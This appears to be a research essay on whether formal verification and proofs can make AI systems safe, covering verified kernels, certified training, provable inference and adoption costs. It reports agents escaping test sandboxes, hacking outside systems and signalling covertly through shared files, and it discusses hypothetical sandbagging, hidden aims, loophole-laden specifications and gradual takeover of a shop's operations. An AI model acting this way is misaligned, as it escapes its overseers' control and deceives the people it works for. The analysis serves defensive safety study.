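For the next phase, the researchers installed the seL4 kernel on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided the computer into partitions. One held the verified, security-critical code. Another ran Linux and an unverified camera application, and DARPA gave the red team full administrator rights there from the start. Boeing set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots, in a similar way. After six weeks, the red team had not broken out of its partition or disrupted either vehicle's flight. In one attack on the quadcopter in the air, the team destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.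 DARPA later repeated the helicopter test in flight with two pilots on board.

The guarantee covers safe flight but not completion of the mission, so the aircraft can still fail at its task. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how, before the redesign, a virus from a USB stick could infect the helicopter's data logger and then its camera software. The camera was guiding the aircraft, so the mission had to stop when the virus folded the camera away. The redesign put the logger and the camera software in separate partitions, but an attacker who starts in the camera's partition can still disable the camera.

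HACMS excluded physical and hardware attacks and assumed the hardware was correct. It later covered some attacks by insiders and suppliers. Neither a maintenance worker who loaded malware nor a camera that arrived with malware installed could make the helicopter leave its permitted area. In August 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to attack the quadcopter, and they also failed, as Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list.

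These results are strong evidence that the finished vehicles were hard to hack, but weaker evidence about how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had no security. The researchers added authentication, a safer programming language and partitions as well as proofs, and they compared the result with the original, not with the same design without the proofs.

In 2011, John Regehr's team reported 325 bugs that random test programs had exposed in various C compilers. The team found bugs in the middle stage of every compiler except CompCert, whose middle stage is verified and which they tested for about six processor-years. The proof eliminated the errors it covered, and the bugs that remained in CompCert were in the parts the proof assumed were correct, namely some unverified code and the model of the hardware.

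### Intrusion, theft and unauthorised actions

Proofs cover software intrusion better than any other threat, because people can specify much of it exactly. For example, a program must not write outside its memory, and a user without permission must not read a file. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK agency ARIA, makes cybersecurity the first application and cites HACMS to show that the approach can work. Ammann thinks widespread verification could end the contest between attackers and defenders, whereas AI that only finds bugs helps both sides.

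Fisher and colleagues are more cautious about how much of security formal verification covers. They address only errors in writing software, and they list other concerns, including weak passwords, bad configuration, untrustworthy users, side channels and faulty hardware. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever fully verify all software. AI-written proofs weaken that prediction, but they don't address risks such as weak passwords.

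The theft of a model's weights is partly an intrusion problem, and the large size of the weights makes it easier to guard against. If the weights take up one terabyte and verified software limits the data centre's outgoing network traffic to one gigabyte a day, copying them out over the network would take about 1,000 days. The limit is easy to specify and does not depend on knowing how the thief got in. However, it protects the weights only if there is no other way out, such as an employee removing a disk.

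Physical access is the main point of dispute here, as it was for DNA synthesisers, because somebody still has to inspect the hardware or trust whoever controls it. Insiders can also misuse a model without stealing its weights. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their existing access to get into Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted, and let colleagues use it too. The weights apparently stayed where they were. A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped this misuse, because using a model transfers very little data.

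An agent's unauthorised actions can be specified formally if "unauthorised" means "not on this list", and some agent software has already been proved to enforce such lists. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone will specify and verify a non-trivial safety property. A spending limit that holds whatever the AI does seems a fair counterexample, though Hatfield-Dodds might reasonably call it trivial compared with the harms people fear most.

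Cases are harder when an action is acceptable for one purpose but not for another. An agent that may send messages can ask a person to do something its own software blocks. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute saw agents take unauthorised actions in tests, including trying to trick a human into running malicious code. A verified framework would have treated the message as permitted text, and the proof would not have covered the person's computer.

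### Biology, manipulation and hidden aims

For biological misuse, people can specify a list of forbidden DNA sequences, but Dickson and Ammann disagree about whether anyone can specify the harm a new sequence could cause. Either way, a guarantee on one synthesiser covers only what people make with that machine. Someone who wants a dangerous virus can look for an older machine or a supplier that does not screen orders, so coverage depends on how many manufacturers adopt the guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover a chatbot's advice on how to work around a laboratory problem, because giving that advice does not involve the synthesiser.

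The two sides disagree least about the threat of manipulation. Dickson and Ammann both doubt that anyone can formally specify safe conversation. Unless the AI is limited to sending fixed messages or answering questions with only one correct answer, a guarantee covers almost none of the risk.

A hidden aim is a fact about what the AI is trying to do, and nobody knows how to state such a fact in terms of weights. Ammann does not propose to do so. The approach is meant to contain a capable AI and get useful work out of it without knowing or correcting its aims. Containment can prevent some of the damage a hidden aim would cause. An agent that secretly wants to steal money still cannot exceed the shop's limit, but it can use whatever freedom the specification leaves, for example by paying the full $500 every day to an accomplice who poses as a customer.

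Loss of control could also happen through many steps that are each allowed. Suppose the shop lets an agent take over one more task every week, first ordering stock, then setting prices, then scheduling staff. After two years, nobody else knows how to run the shop and the owner can no longer realistically switch the agent off, even though the agent has not broken a rule about any single action.

Some of this can be specified, because an invariant can cover the whole history as easily as the latest step. For example, the shop could require that employees carry out at least a fifth of all orders by hand each month. Deciding which totals to limit is difficult because nobody has a formal definition of people remaining in control. An owner who limits the share of orders the AI handles may not think to limit the share of prices it sets.

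OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some evidence that long tasks produce failures people do not foresee. During limited internal use of a model built for such tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. If testers did not anticipate those failures, people writing a specification might not have either.

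Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying an AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone verifies it again. The proof then doesn't have to cover the distant future. This works only while shutting down is still acceptable, and the shop's owner gave up that option.

Ammann limits the approach to AI that is capable enough to help malicious people cause large-scale harm but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. An AI that could do the latter might act in ways that no existing world model includes. Ammann considers the approach suited to areas with solid scientific understanding and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It does not suit problems that depend on what one particular person will do, although it can handle large groups whose behaviour averages out.

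Ammann argues that many narrow guarantees could still add up to broad protection, especially for critical infrastructure. One critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could do if it were used only where such guarantees are possible. Nobody has given a good estimate. This fraction matters because developers will continue to use AI for the rest, which includes nearly all work that involves advice, persuasion or judgement.

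### Incidents from 2026

If this sorting is right, it should show which recent failures a proof could have prevented. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that escaped a closed environment during July tests of their hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot.

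The agents exploited flaws in software that OpenAI used to supply them with program packages, and later in software at Hugging Face. Software proven to enforce its access rules would have blocked those steps. But the agents also used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Such a proof would not have prevented this, because software that accepts a valid credential is meeting its specification.

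The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they communicated by leaving files in the shared package service. Operating-system researchers can specify and prove this kind of isolation. The seL4 team, for example, has proved that in a suitable configuration one partition cannot influence another. A similar proof for OpenAI's agents would have failed once the formal model included the shared service, because every agent could reach it. The failure would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to require isolation between agents as well as from the internet.

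After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that ran some of the tests had left the machines with internet access. The models were told in their instructions that they had none.

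A proof about the software around these agents would have been correct but useless, because it would have assumed, as Moon and Varshney's theorem does, that every effect on the outside world passes through the checked interface. That assumption was false from the start. Someone could have caught the mistake by checking the network settings before each test, which takes much less work than a proof. Verifying the victims' software could have addressed only some of the weaknesses Claude used. These included weak passwords and pages that required no login, but in one incident Claude also made a database treat data as commands, which verified input-handling software can rule out.

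A proof about the test environment could therefore have prevented OpenAI's escape, but none of Anthropic's three incidents. Regulators may not care much about this difference. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the EU could open investigations of both companies in December, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

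Some failures would be almost impossible to capture in a specification. For example, a model asked to help a laboratory with safety research might deliberately do poor work without saying so.

A model that submits poor work breaks no access rule, so even a perfect gatekeeper would let the work through. A specification could require the model to do its best, but it would have to define what that is, and the laboratory may not know how well the model can do. If the task is to write a program with a proof, a verifier can reject a bad answer, but the rejection does not show whether the model was unable to do better or chose not to.

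The laboratory could look for a gap by giving the model similar tasks, some presented as safety research and some not, and comparing the results. Sampling could put a statistical limit on the gap, but only for tasks like those sampled. The limit would mean little if the model could tell which tasks were part of the comparison.

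## What a guaranteed system costs to use

A guarantee that covers a serious risk achieves little if people prefer to use a system without one. AI has made some guarantees easier to obtain, but using a guaranteed system has separate drawbacks each time it runs. CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks that its agent completed, and would have done so even if proving them correct had taken no effort.

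### The alignment tax

An AI system is aligned if it aims at what its developers or users intend. The alignment tax is the extra resources an aligned system needs, and the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one. As markovial explains in *Alignment Tax*, those resources include money, developers' time and computing power. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If it were so high that the aligned system could do nothing useful, people could choose only between an unaligned system and none. The same measure applies to a guarantee that limits what a system does without changing its aims.

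*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to accept it, which requires willing companies or governments. The other is to reduce it, by designing algorithms that are easier to align from the start or by transforming existing algorithms so that they become aligned. Training a neural network so that it is easier to verify is an attempt at the same kind of design, and researchers have measured the tax it imposes.

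### Accuracy lost to verifiable training

For each training picture, the training program computes interval bounds on the network's scores over every permitted change to the pixels. It then penalises the network for the worst case that the bounds allow. Each layer multiplies the width of the intervals by the absolute size of its weights, so the penalty favours small weights. That probably leaves the network less able to tell similar pictures apart. In the basic version, developers balance the two aims with a number κ between 0 and 1:

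```
loss = κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 - κ) × (worst-case loss)
```

Training lowers this loss, and κ = 1 gives an ordinary network.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several such methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, one of the best networks labelled 82.0% of unchanged pictures correctly, and a verifier proved for 64.1% that the label was correct and no such change could alter it. With changes of up to 8 steps, typical figures were 54% and 35%. Ordinary networks have long exceeded 95% accuracy, but the best of them are also much larger, so verifiability does not account for the whole gap.

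The true figures are a little worse. Like most researchers in the field, Kaulen and colleagues tuned their networks on the test pictures, and accuracy fell when they used separate pictures for tuning. They also found that the newest methods barely improve on the original one for the larger changes.

Guaranteed systems lose much less accuracy on easy tasks. One network classified 98.5% of handwritten digits correctly and had provably stable labels for 94.0%, even though each pixel could change by up to 30% of its range. On a harder set of images with 200 categories, where each pixel could change by only one step, a good result was 40% accuracy and provably stable labels for 31%. Few companies would accept such low accuracy for protection against changes too small to see.

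### Safe actions that a sound model forbids

A gatekeeper based on a sound model also refuses some actions that would have been safe. Suppose the shop pays some refunds in euros, which its bank converts the next day, and the limit is still $500. A euro costs $1.10 today, but the shop's model allows for any price up to $1.25 by tomorrow. The gatekeeper can approve at most €400, which would cost $500 at the highest price. If the price stays at $1.10, the gatekeeper has refused 12% of the €454 that the shop could have safely paid.

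To stay within the limit even in a currency crisis that pushed the euro to $2.00, the gatekeeper would have to stop at €250. It would then refuse 45% of refunds on every busy day, whether or not a crisis ever came. The gatekeeper becomes more conservative, and refuses more refunds, with each rare event that the model has to include.

Better information reduces it. If the bank agreed to fix the exchange rate at the moment of each refund, the gatekeeper could approve the full €454.

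Kaulen and colleagues list two published results for a single CIFAR-10 network that show the same effect in a verifier. A fast, sound check proved the label correct and stable for 51% of pictures, while a slower, complete verifier did so for 63%. A gatekeeper that relied on the fast check would refuse about a fifth of the pictures that the slower one can prove safe. The slower verifier may need minutes for a single picture, which is too long for a moving car.

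### Proving which model answered

A proof about a network's weights does not help users if the provider runs different weights. Users see only the text, so a provider could save money by quietly substituting a smaller model. A routing service or an attacker could make the same switch, as Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights, then proves that the committed model produced each answer. This proof does not show that the answer is true or harmless.

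These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. In May 2026, the most capable system took about 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Six months later, Anthropic and several academic cryptographers released FlashProve, which handles a model about 30 times larger.

| System | Parameters in the model | Proving time |
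|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 223 seconds for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32.5 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

Proving a model's output still takes far longer than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an efficient server needs to process the same prompt, and by default each proof checks only one new token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that Sable's proofs, which cover a whole reply, take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, or about 90 times as long as running it with faster serving software. In rented computing time, a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, compared with about 0.13 cents for running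 the model.

Some older estimates of proving time were far too high. *DiFR* (2025) repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, which multiplies 803 seconds by 2,000. The multiplication is a mistake because a model can process a finished reply in one pass, and the 803 seconds already covered 2,048 tokens.

Proofs take so much computation because the prover has to account for every step of the calculation. The prover turns the steps into equations between whole numbers, commits to the intermediate values so it cannot change them later, and then answers random checks on the equations. For one 4,096-token sequence, Sable commits to 117 billion numbers and makes 108 billion table lookups.

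The equations also require a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, to avoid rounding differences between machines. The version Solberg tested picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. It scores 81.8% instead of 83.2% on a test of general knowledge, and 88.0% instead of 88.6% on school mathematics. Sable also leaks information about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. It therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

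A provider can save time by proving less. Song's system checks a random sample of the steps in each reply, and at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation undetected. Even with this sampling, proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 103 times as long as producing it. Song proposes proving only 1% of replies, chosen at random after the provider has committed to them. This would take roughly double the time needed to produce the replies alone. If a provider cheated on 300 replies, the audit would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

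Other methods slow the system far less but have other drawbacks. Some chips, for example, can sign a statement of which program they ran, but users have to trust the manufacturer. Song cites a slowdown of 2.9% for such a chip when it is busy and 15.4% when it handles one request at a time.

When a model's weights are public, users can check a server's computations themselves. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the server does the large matrix multiplications, and the user's computer does the rest and checks the server's results. Suppose the server returns y as the product of a matrix M and a list of numbers x. The user could recompute a few randomly chosen entries of y, but might miss a single wrong one. *Maverick* therefore first mixes the entries with an error-correcting code, so that one error affects many of them and a few random checks are likely to catch it. With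 this method, a laptop could generate and check 7 to 15 tokens per second from a 400-billion-parameter model, with almost no extra work for the server.

### Will competitors use it?

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that doing so is no substitute for work on AI safety. Explicit software, in which somebody has written out the rules, will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Companies will use explicit software where it works better, but a company that insisted on it elsewhere would lose customers to rivals that used ordinary AI, and the risks of that AI would remain.

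The results for image classifiers support this objection, since those networks are themselves products of machine learning and still lose a lot of accuracy when developers train them for verification. The objection is weaker against a gatekeeper, because a company can keep its best model and check only what the model does. The shop's payment program adds one comparison per payment, so almost its only drawback is that it refuses some refunds unnecessarily. Coding agents may also reduce the number of tasks that need machine learning, by writing ordinary programs for jobs that people now give to a language model.

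Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers could avoid the problem by building AI that only gives advice. Someone could turn such a tool into an agent by writing a short loop that asks it for the best next action as a robot command, carries out the command, and asks again. A gatekeeper on the robot could still check every command, but whoever writes the loop might not install one.

### Paying only for the risky tasks

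A company can reduce the tax by using the guaranteed system only where a failure would be catastrophic. If a share s of its AI spending goes on those tasks, and the guaranteed system costs k times as much as the ordinary one, then:

```
total cost = 1 + s × (k - 1)
```

If a guarantee makes work ten times as expensive but applies to only 1% of it, the total cost rises by 9% (1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.09). If it makes work a hundred times as expensive but applies to only 0.1% of it, the total rises by about 10%. An expensive guarantee could therefore survive competition if it covers a small enough share of the work. For example, a bank that lets an AI approve a million-dollar transfer would hardly notice paying another 6.4 cents for a proof of which model approved it.

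The calculation uses shares of spending, which can differ greatly from shares of tasks. If the riskiest 1% of tasks are long ones that use 20% of the computing power, making them ten times as expensive nearly triples total spending. Some users would also pay far more than the average. A laboratory that does only risky biology would pay ten times as much for all its AI work, and would have the strongest reason to find a supplier without guarantees.

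The savings also depend on recognising the risky tasks before they start. Suppose a company has a million tasks, of which 10,000 are risky. Its filter catches 99% of the risky ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it sends 9,900 risky tasks and 49,500 harmless ones to the expensive system. If all tasks are the same size, costs rise by 53%, compared with 9% for a perfect filter, and 100 risky tasks still run without a guarantee. A filter that flagged fewer tasks would save money but probably miss more of the risky ones.

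Companies protect their money by giving only a few employees access to the bank account and making everyone else send them requests, so nobody has to predict which projects might lead to theft. A company could likewise let only the guaranteed system make payments, operate a DNA synthesiser or change the code that trains new models. An ordinary AI could do the rest of each task, so the extra cost would apply only to those actions.

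This works well for harms that can only happen through a few known actions, provided the list is complete and nothing can bypass the guaranteed system. Anthropic's testers believed their machines had no internet access, so they had no reason to treat an attack on a practice target as an attack on a real company. Other harms involve no action that looks dangerous. The agent that took over one more of the shop's jobs each week would have stayed on the cheap system throughout, and so would a chatbot that answered a weapon-maker's questions one harmless-looking piece at a time.

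An AI with a hidden aim would also have a reason to do its damage in the 99% of tasks that carry no guarantee. Random audits of those tasks would probably expose repeated misbehavior, as they would expose a provider that cheats on hundreds of replies. But if one task is enough to cause a catastrophe, auditing 1% of the tasks would miss it 99 times in 100.

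## Would cheaper guarantees change outcomes if alignment is hard?

Anyone who expects an AI to have hidden aims will want a guarantee on every task, including the 99% that look harmless. If guarantees make work ten times as expensive, this multiplies the whole bill by ten, and few companies would pay that voluntarily. A large fall in the price of guarantees could therefore matter most to people who think alignment is hard. Their argument has six premises:

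1. Training and testing may not be enough to make powerful AI safe.
2. A proof holds whatever the AI wants.
3. Price decides whether people use proofs.
4. The price can fall far enough in time.
5. The properties that people can prove include the ones that decide the outcome.
6. Enough developers adopt the guarantees.

Tegmark and Omohundro defended most of these in 2023. They called alignment work valuable but inadequate, partly because malicious people can misuse open-source AI. They also argued that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, so people can check its safety proofs without knowing its goals. They expected AI to make such proofs routine, and they wanted the law to require them.

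Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro recommended their 2024 projects, including the unpickable lock, because they expected AI to make formal verification much cheaper. Dalrymple and colleagues focused more on what people could prove, and set out what a guarantee about effects on the world would have to contain. In 2025 Tegmark proposed that developers stop deploying their most powerful neural networks and use them only to produce verified software.

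If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true would be only 26%. But some of them can be partly true. For example, guarantees would still help if only half of all developers adopted them.

### A rough calculation

The following formula allows for partial success:

```
reduction in risk = chance that alignment fails
                    × coverage
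                    × adoption
                    × chance that the assumptions hold
```

Here coverage is the share of harm from misaligned AI that guarantees would rule out if everyone used them. Adoption is the share of relevant systems that have guarantees.

Estimates of the chance that alignment fails vary widely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, then a PhD student in AI safety at Berkeley, gave an "extremely rough" guess in August 2019 of a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. Adam Gleave, another researcher AI Impacts interviewed that month, gave about a 10% chance that AI safety is as hard as the most pessimistic researchers believe. Neither figure is exactly the chance that alignment fails, and both predate today's AI, but 10% is a reasonable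 figure for an optimist, while a pessimist might say 80%.

The values for coverage, adoption and assumptions in this table are invented:

| Case | Alignment fails | Coverage | Adoption | Assumptions hold | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 points |
| Pessimist about alignment only | 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.8 points |
| Same pessimist, everyone adopts | 80% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 21.6 points |
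| Pessimist about everything | 80% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 points |

With the other values fixed, guarantees remove eight times as much risk for the pessimist as for the optimist. This is the main reason to think cheap guarantees matter more if alignment is hard.

Cheaper guarantees would help mainly because more systems would have them. Engineers could also verify more components, which would raise coverage somewhat, but a lower price would not make a hidden aim easier to define or the assumptions more likely to hold. Making guarantees free could at most double the benefit if half of the relevant systems already had them, but could multiply it by up to 100 if only 1% had them and price was the reason.

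The last row shows why pessimism about alignment may not favour guarantees. An AI capable enough to hide its aims during training will probably also look for effects that the specification leaves out, which lowers coverage. It may attack the hardware or deceive the people who maintain it, which makes the guarantee's assumptions less likely to hold. And if alignment fails because companies are racing, those companies are also less likely to adopt anything that slows them down. Someone who is pessimistic for all these reasons should expect about as little from guarantees as the optimist does.

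The formula also assumes that every adopter removes the same amount of risk. Suppose instead that ten developers each run a system with an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If five developers adopt perfect guarantees, it falls to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so half of the developers have removed only a quarter of the risk. The first developer to adopt pays the full price but lowers the risk by less than three percentage points. After nine have adopted, the risk is still 20%, all of it from the one holdout.

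### Does the lack of a proof mean disaster?

In 2019 Shah started an exchange about proofs on an online forum for alignment researchers. He distinguished two claims that people often conflate. He was unsure whether building powerful AI without something close to a proof of safety would be irresponsible, but he disagreed that it would almost inevitably end in catastrophe.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended the second. He argued that a powerful AI will pursue some goal very hard, so a small error in stating the goal can be disastrous, as with a carelessly worded wish to a genie. People can test the stated goal against the cases they think of, but a more intelligent AI will find loopholes they missed.

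Shah replied that tests could go beyond checking outputs. Researchers could study what an AI would do if it had far more power, or look inside it for signs that it was considering whether it could deceive someone. Wentworth thought that anyone who could do this reliably would be close to a proof. Shah disagreed, because a proof has to cover every situation rather than just the one being tested.

Wentworth answered with the example of a program that sorts a list. A list is in order if no item is larger than the next one, and a well-designed program makes that true step by step. The idea behind the program therefore also supplies the proof that it is correct, and nobody has to go through every possible list. Wentworth expected the same to happen with AI once researchers worked out what it means for a system to be aligned. A team of experts might then need a year or two to produce the proof.

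Wentworth thought the proofs themselves mattered little. He took the lack of a proof as a sign that people did not understand the system well enough to predict whether it was safe. Engineers who understand bridges can make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which quantity to double to make an AI safer. Shah pointed to crash tests and wind tunnels, and doubted that words like "deception" have definitions precise enough for a proof. Wentworth replied that engineers use such tests to check a design they already have good reasons to think is safe.

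Wentworth's position gives little support to the argument from price. If an AI writes a million-line proof that no person can follow, the theorem is still true, but the proof no longer shows that anyone understands the system. Wentworth thought a definition of alignment was missing, and cheaper proofs do not provide one. The argument from price depends on proofs that are useful in themselves, such as the proof that the shop's payments stay within $500.

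Abram Demski, another participant, worried that very capable systems might fail in ways that weaker ones never do, so tests on today's AI would give no warning. Shah expected smaller failures with the same causes to come first, giving people a chance to notice and fix them. The 2026 escapes from test environments support his prediction that smaller failures would come first. He recognised that people would disagree about whether developers would then fix the cause or only the symptom.

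Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also took part, questioned whether a proof that an AI "will be beneficial" would settle much. Someone would first have to define "beneficial" formally, and the definition would earn confidence only if many capable people searched it for flaws and found none. They could search the AI's design in the same way, and use proofs or tests for narrower properties, such as whether a system stays stable when it modifies itself. This view fits the guarantees that engineers can produce today better than either of Shah's original claims.

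Tegmark and Omohundro used a different argument to reach a conclusion close to Wentworth's. They argued that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AI will very likely find a vulnerability and exploit it. This is too strong if it means that every unproved system is unsafe, since the repaired payout routine was just as safe before anyone wrote its proof. They are more convincing when they distinguish a world that happens to be safe from one where people have good reason to be confident that it is. Without a proof, the shop's owner could not easily have told the repaired routine from the one that loses $43 million.

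### Letting an untrusted AI write the specification

A proof itself holds regardless of the AI's goals, because the proof checker's kernel rejects every invalid step. But a guarantee that is easy to produce also needs a specification that is easy to produce, and often a world model. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep people in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. Ammann advises against letting AI write world models without human involvement, because a misaligned AI could introduce errors on purpose. She would have narrow AI systems assist human experts, and keep the world models simple enough for people to check.

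Suppose the shop's owner asks an AI for a program that limits refunds to $500 a day. The AI is secretly working with a group of thieves, and it drafts this specification:

```
No customer receives more than $500 in refunds on any day.
```

This looks like what the owner asked for. The AI then writes a program and a correct proof, and the kernel accepts the proof. If 100 thieves each open a customer account, the program can pay them $50,000 a day.

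A careful owner would probably notice the loophole in a one-line specification but might miss it in a 4,000-line one. The usual ways of catching mistakes also work less well against an opponent. If one reviewer misses an honest mistake one time in 20, two independent reviewers will both miss it only one time in 400. But a misaligned AI that understands the reviewers can choose a loophole that neither is likely to notice. A second AI could search for loopholes, but this works only if the two AIs do not cooperate or share the same blind spots.

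How much work a guarantee takes depends partly on alignment. AI reduces the work of writing proofs whether or not it is aligned. It greatly reduces the work of producing trustworthy specifications only if people can rely on its help, and in that case they have less need of the guarantee. If alignment fails, people have to check the specifications themselves, which is manageable for a spending limit but could take years for a model of a chemical plant.

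A commenter on Dalrymple and colleagues' paper raised a similar problem about the world model. To decide whether an AI may run a piece of code, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code that exploits an unknown security flaw. If it couldn't, it would have to forbid all code to stay sound. The commenter thought that a model that could would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI. In practice, people would have to get that intelligence from another AI, which they may have no better reason to trust. Limiting what any program can reach would avoid the problem, but it would also mean forbidding many useful programs.

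### Is price what stops people?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering after decades on the fringe. This is plausible because the price of software proofs has fallen steeply. But price may not be the main obstacle. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, Wayne argues that the usual explanation, that these methods are too expensive, is partly true but doesn't explain very much.

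The seL4 kernel and its proofs have been open source since 2014, so nobody has to pay for the original 20 or so person-years of work. Yet most computers still run unverified kernels. A company that switched would have to adapt its existing programs and find or write drivers for its hardware, and its customers might not notice any improvement. A cheaper proof does not reduce these costs of changing a product, although AI should lower them too.

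Even if price is the obstacle, it has to fall well before dangerous AI arrives. Tegmark reported in 2025 that AI's success rate on one verification benchmark had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In these tasks, people supply the program and the AI only has to prove that the program meets its specification. But the same progress that makes proofs cheap also brings dangerous AI closer, so the outcome depends on how long people have cheap proofs before dangerous AI arrives.

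Much of the work in that interval has little to do with writing proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories and supply chains that produce them. They want these chips to run only "proof-carrying code", an idea that George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program's supplier includes a proof that the program meets a specification, and the chip checks the proof before running the program.

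Suppose every new AI chip had such a check from tomorrow, and owners replaced a fifth of today's chips each year. After three years, 40% of today's chips would still run any program their owners liked. Making proofs free would not speed up this replacement. Governments and manufacturers would also first have to agree on a standard, design the hardware and convince one another that nobody could bypass it.

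### Verified tools and the loop around them

Tegmark's plan avoids having to verify a large neural network. Developers would use the network to discover an algorithm, then have AI rewrite the algorithm as ordinary software and prove that the software meets its specification. Tegmark compares this to a brilliant scientist finding a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask for the method as a program and check the program, rather than put the scientist in the rocket to steer it.

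In 2023, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then analyzed the network and generated a Python program that did the same task digit by digit, carrying where necessary. The researchers translated this program into Dafny and proved that it adds every pair of numbers correctly, including pairs that were not in the network's training data.

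Addition is an ideal case because it has a short algorithm and an exact specification. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into programs, much as people, unlike cats, can write down some of what they know. This may be true, but nobody has a specification for good advice or a well-judged apology, so companies would still want ordinary AI for such work.

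Hatfield-Dodds's objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that a short loop turns a tool into an agent, is also aimed at plans of this kind, but it is a weak objection to the verified software itself. A verified rocket controller running in a loop steers the rocket as its engineers intended, and a verified adding program in a loop can still only add. The danger comes from the general-purpose network that discovered the algorithms, because it still exists afterward and anyone with access can run it in a loop.

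Omohundro agrees that the conversion is easy and says this is the reason for his work. He wants powerful AI to accept only formally stated problems and return only solutions with proofs, so it would not answer open questions such as what a robot should do next. But someone who steals or downloads the weights can remove that restriction. Omohundro noted in early 2025 that control would be simpler if dangerous AI always needed enormous data centres, which governments could regulate, but he feared that models small enough to run on a phone might soon be able to cause harm.

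The alternative is to build the checks into the equipment an AI would need to do damage. Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory, spread it with drones and publicise the attack with automated accounts. Checks could stop the chips from running the design program, the synthesiser from making the DNA, and the drones from flying. A working check at any essential stage would stop the attack.

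This raises coverage only if the terrorists cannot find equipment without the checks. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want global standards, which they compare to the approval a new drug needs before a company can sell it. Tegmark would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds. Such a law could get companies to adopt guarantees even if guarantees remained expensive, although companies would resist the law less if guarantees were cheap.

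### Rivals who do not trust one another

Ammann argues that guarantees could also help rivals cooperate. A developer may be willing to limit its AI if it can be sure that its competitors will accept the same limits. Ordinary safety tests provide little of that assurance, because a competitor would have to see confidential details to believe the results. Anyone can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, also lets the company keep its methods secret.

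To see when this would help, suppose two developers each decide whether to use guarantees. The table shows what one of them earns:

| | Rival uses guarantees | Rival goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Uses guarantees | 100 | 60 |
| Goes without | 80 | 80 |

A developer that thinks there is a 40% chance its rival will use guarantees expects to earn 76 by using them and 80 by going without, so it goes without. If a proof raises that estimate to 95%, it expects to earn 98 by using them. Here, only distrust prevents the developers from reaching the outcome they both prefer.

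Now suppose that a developer who skips guarantees can take customers from a rival who uses them, and earns 120 instead of 80. Skipping guarantees then earns a developer 20 more whatever the rival does, so a proof about the rival would not by itself change the developer's choice. The developers would need an agreement with a penalty of more than 20 for breaking it. Proofs would still be useful, because without them neither developer could be confident of detecting a violation.

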